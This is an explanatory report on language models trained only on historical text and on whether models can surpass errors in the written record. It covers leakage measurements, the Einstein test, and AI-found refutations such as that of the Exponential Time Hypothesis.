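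The larger difficulty is that most questions have no quick, automatic check. A computer can run a program's tests millions of times during training, but nobody can repeat a brain scan for every answer about how much of the brain people use. For questions like that, the reward still has to come from documents or people.

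## Beyond the written record: models of old text and overturned expert beliefs

Later research settles some questions that have no quick check. Text from before 1931 contains many claims that scientists later overturned, so researchers can check whether a model trained only on that text repeats them. Owain Evans, first author of *Truthful AI*, calls such systems vintage models. A more ambitious test is whether a vintage model can reach a truth that nobody had written down at the time.

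### Models trained on old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, which are out of copyright in the United States. This training set is less than a fiftieth the size of FineWeb.

All of the text came from paper, and transcription software makes many mistakes on old print. For the same amount of computation, models trained on text transcribed by ordinary software reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it inserted modern facts into its transcriptions of old pages.

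TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them from books in Harvard's library. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a much smaller model on texts from 1800 to 1875. Asked about computers, which were beyond its corpus, it described one as a "hypertrophied lung". Wilkowski (2026) points out in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that the question does have an answer for a model of 1913, because a computer was then a person who did calculations.

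Larger versions have been slow to arrive. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest vintage models. In October Wilkowski wrote that there was still too little ready-to-use historical text to train a very large one. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 is no substitute because, as Yakura and colleagues note, this does not reliably remove what the model learned about later events.

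### Facts from after the cutoff

A vintage model is useful for these tests only if its corpus contains nothing written after its cutoff date. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

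Luo and colleagues measured this leakage with 1,744 questions, each describing a historical event from 1700 to 2025 for the model to explain. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it adds accurate information to the description, even without the right year. GPT-1900 is a model by Michael Hla, an independent researcher.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Correct, events before cutoff | Correct, events after cutoff |
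|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The leakage looks tiny, but the models that show the least of it also recall the least. TimeCapsule could have many modern pages in its corpus and still fail every question about them. Searching the corpus would be a safer check than relying on the model's answers.

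Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to dates in library records. For a journal, the recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated to the Victorian era. A few documents can determine a model's answer if nothing else in its training text contradicts them, so one misdated physics journal could spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

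Post-training can also introduce modern influence into a model of old text. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They tried to keep modern influence out but accept that some got in. TypewriterLM's makers were stricter and allowed only answers built from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of function words.

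### Whether vintage models repeat the errors of their time

We expect a vintage model to repeat any error that most of its sources shared. The closest thing to a test is a benchmark in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), with 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Nearly all the reference answers come from texts of the period. *Chronologic* compares talkie with a model that has the same architecture but was trained on modern web pages, counting how often each base model gave a reference answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

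| Type of question | talkie | Twin trained on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage to fit a context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Talkie is the better match for its period. But where a period text was mistaken, this scoring rewards repeating the mistake. The results therefore show that talkie follows its corpus, but not whether it ever improves on it. The vintage models are also limited as imitators, since they did worse than commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

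Prejudice is one kind of error that many old sources shared. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that three researchers analysed talkie and found serious historical distortions. Its headline describes the model as exclusionary, racist and sexist. Levine and colleagues themselves warn that talkie reflects the values of the texts it was trained on and can produce offensive answers.

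Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would ask a vintage model questions that most experts of its time got wrong and grade the answers against current knowledge. Continental drift would be a good question for talkie, because Alfred Wegener had proposed it well before 1930 and most geologists had rejected it. Researchers could count how many documents in the corpus took each side and check whether the model's answers or a truth probe's results ever matched the minority view. This is already possible for 1913, since Luo and colleagues have released their data. Tests of school science are not enough, because a model can answer many of the questions with knowledge that was already in old textbooks.

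### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) broadened the proposal to require an AI system to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently.

Hla tried something like this with a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in *Nature*, describes the prompts. Hla told the model about observations physicists could already make, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which later led to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate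 pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, writing plausible physics prose without connecting the observations.

The near miss is weak evidence of discovery. Someone who already knows the right answer can pick out a promising sentence from many bad ones, but then that person has done the selecting, not the model. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, so the idea that light comes in pieces was already in the written record. And GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written, according to Luo and colleagues, so it may have picked up some modern physics from those answers.

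We can't learn much from the failures either. A model with 3.29 billion parameters that can produce an accurate statement about only 13.5% of the events from the period its corpus covers was unlikely to invent relativity. Hla has since released *GPT-1905*, which learned from about 40 billion tokens. Its cutoff is just before Einstein's 1905 papers, so its corpus includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron. That leaves a shorter step to special relativity, but *GPT-1905* is the same size as the earlier model.

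Levine and colleagues report a more modest result. They showed talkie several short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter forward five places, talkie wrote the one that shifts it back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Success rates rose slowly with scale. No text from before 1931 contains any Python, so a model can do a little with information in its prompt that was absent from its corpus.

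Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that scale won't be enough. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases, but Einstein could not have found the axioms of general relativity by either method, because deduction starts from axioms and there was too little data for induction. He needed what philosophers call abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and Zahavy holds that language models have no mechanism for it. This is also an objection to the compression argument, since a theory can't save much space when there is little data yet to describe. But the argument concerns what models can do in principle, and no vintage model has been large enough to test it.

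An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues is relevant to the same point, though it used simulated planets instead of text. 张 reports that they trained a model on many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned enough about the orbits to predict them, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each system.

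Mullainathan was more impressed when, in May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan considered this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it mostly combined ideas from the existing literature. The disproof also shows that a model can be right when it contradicts an expert's published belief.

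### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A bigger reversal of this kind came in October 2026, in the theory of computation. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which needs at least one of three variables to have a particular value. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations to try. Better algorithms skip most of them, but the time they need still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that it always would. In other words, there is some constant $\delta > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

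$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps in the worst case. To refute this, an algorithm has to run in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would qualify, for instance. With 10,000 variables that is $2^{100}$ steps, while the hypothesis with $\delta = 0.1$ would require $2^{1000}$.

Many papers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard, usually without asserting that it was true. A typical theorem stated that *if* the hypothesis holds, then some scheduling or routing problem has no fast algorithm. Those theorems are still correct, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard. A literature can therefore rely heavily on a false hypothesis while containing few false sentences.

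On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The strong version of the hypothesis, which makes a more precise claim about related problems, is also false. Whether P equals NP is still open, because an algorithm can run faster than $2^{\delta n}$ time for every $\delta$ and still be too slow to count as efficient.

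Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how people could be sure of the result so quickly. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the statement at the top matches the hypothesis, but that means reading a few lines instead of a whole proof. Researchers also posted simpler proofs within days, so the result no longer depends on one long argument.

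### Three more expert assumptions

Two related assumptions had proved false earlier that month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. Researchers had assumed that the number of steps must grow about as fast as $n^2$ for the first and $n^3$ for the second. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

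For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The old belief was very nearly right as a practical guide, but it was wrong about what is possible, and no amount of experience with running programs would have revealed the error.

The third assumption concerned the security of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of a key, so that a key meant to need $2^{128}$ steps to break would need about $2^{64}$. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

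Two years of review had turned up no such attack on HAWK, and people reasonably took this as evidence that there was none. The record was therefore misleading even though, unlike a myth, it contained no false attack or false proof of safety. A model that only imitated those reviews would have had no attack to report.

### Errors in worked solutions and in Wikipedia

Models can also be right when the human solutions used to grade them are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. The problems were unpublished, so a model could not copy the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because they disagreed with the human solutions, but a second check found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

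This partly gets around the problem that experts' knowledge limits what a test can detect. The physicists did not have to trust the model, because they could compare the two calculations and find the step where the results diverged. But this works only when the model and the expert disagree. If both make the same mistake, the model's answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks it.

Encyclopedias rarely include derivations that can be checked, but they can contradict themselves. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a statement from Wikipedia, searches other articles and reports possible conflicts. They used it to estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Experienced editors using the system found 64.7% more inconsistencies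 in the same amount of time.

The results were much less reliable without an editor. The best fully automatic system had an AUC of 0.751 on the researchers' test set. Contradictions are rare, so a detector at that level raises many false alarms. Out of 1,000 facts, 33 are contradictory. A detector that flagged 75% of those and 25% of the others would give about 25 correct warnings and 242 false ones, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct.

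A contradiction also shows only that at least one of the two statements is wrong. Somebody has to check the sources to find out which. If every article repeats the same error, there is no contradiction to find, so this method, like voting, works best on scattered errors.

### How checking differs from voting

In mathematics, a single valid argument outweighs any number of papers that assumed the opposite. Imagine that a model makes 50,000 attempts to settle a question on which the literature is wrong, and that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct refutation. A majority vote over the attempts would side with the literature. But the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

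$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%,$$

and a proof checker will pick it out. Without a checker, the same 50,000 attempts would contain about five correct arguments that nobody could tell from the rest.

A model still needs imitation to learn the definitions and techniques that make even a rare success possible. Long reasoning and training with checked rewards can then make successes more common. The refutations in computer science show that this combination can overturn a belief held throughout the literature, which greedy decoding from a frequency-matching model could not have done. They don't show how much each part contributed.

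These successes all came in closed spaces with clean data or fixed rules. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries under these conditions, including ones people could not make, but he argues that most science first requires people to agree on what counts as data. His example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Its data already fitted those laws, so somebody else had already separated the signal from the noise.

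Collins concludes that AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery without taking part in a scientific community. That seems too strong, because a model can already propose an explanation that people then test, and some research groups let robots run experiments that an AI system has planned. But the checking is as slow as the experiment, and a clinical trial of a new treatment can take years. In history, the document that would settle a question may not have survived. Even in physics, *TheoPhysEval* tests whether a calculation is right, but a correct calculation can still rest on a theory that doesn't describe the world.

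### What a model would have answered directly

Without the search and the proof, a model asked about the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September 2026 would probably have replied that it was unproven but widely believed. That was true at the time and was the best answer the written record could support. If the user had insisted on a yes or a no, the model would most likely have given the answer the literature favored.

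No one seems to have run this test, but researchers still could. For this one question, any model whose training text ends before October 2026 counts as a vintage model, and it is far larger than talkie. Researchers could compare its quick answers with its conclusions after hours of work.

Some evidence from older science suggests that models recall which side won without being able to judge it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model five cases, three of them from history, and asked which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics, it was right in 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It still got one case, relativistic mass against Lorentz's aether, right every time, perhaps because it recognised the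 physics. On the other four cases, its accuracy without names was only 35%. The study tested one fairly small model on very few cases, and choosing between two finished explanations is a different task from working out a proof.

Later models will be trained on the refutation, but also on many more older papers that assume the hypothesis. Matching the frequency of claims in that text could be enough to make a model repeat the old belief in some contexts, for example when a prompt reads like the introduction to a paper from 2015. The refutation has an advantage over most corrections of popular myths, because people are unlikely to keep arguing against it.
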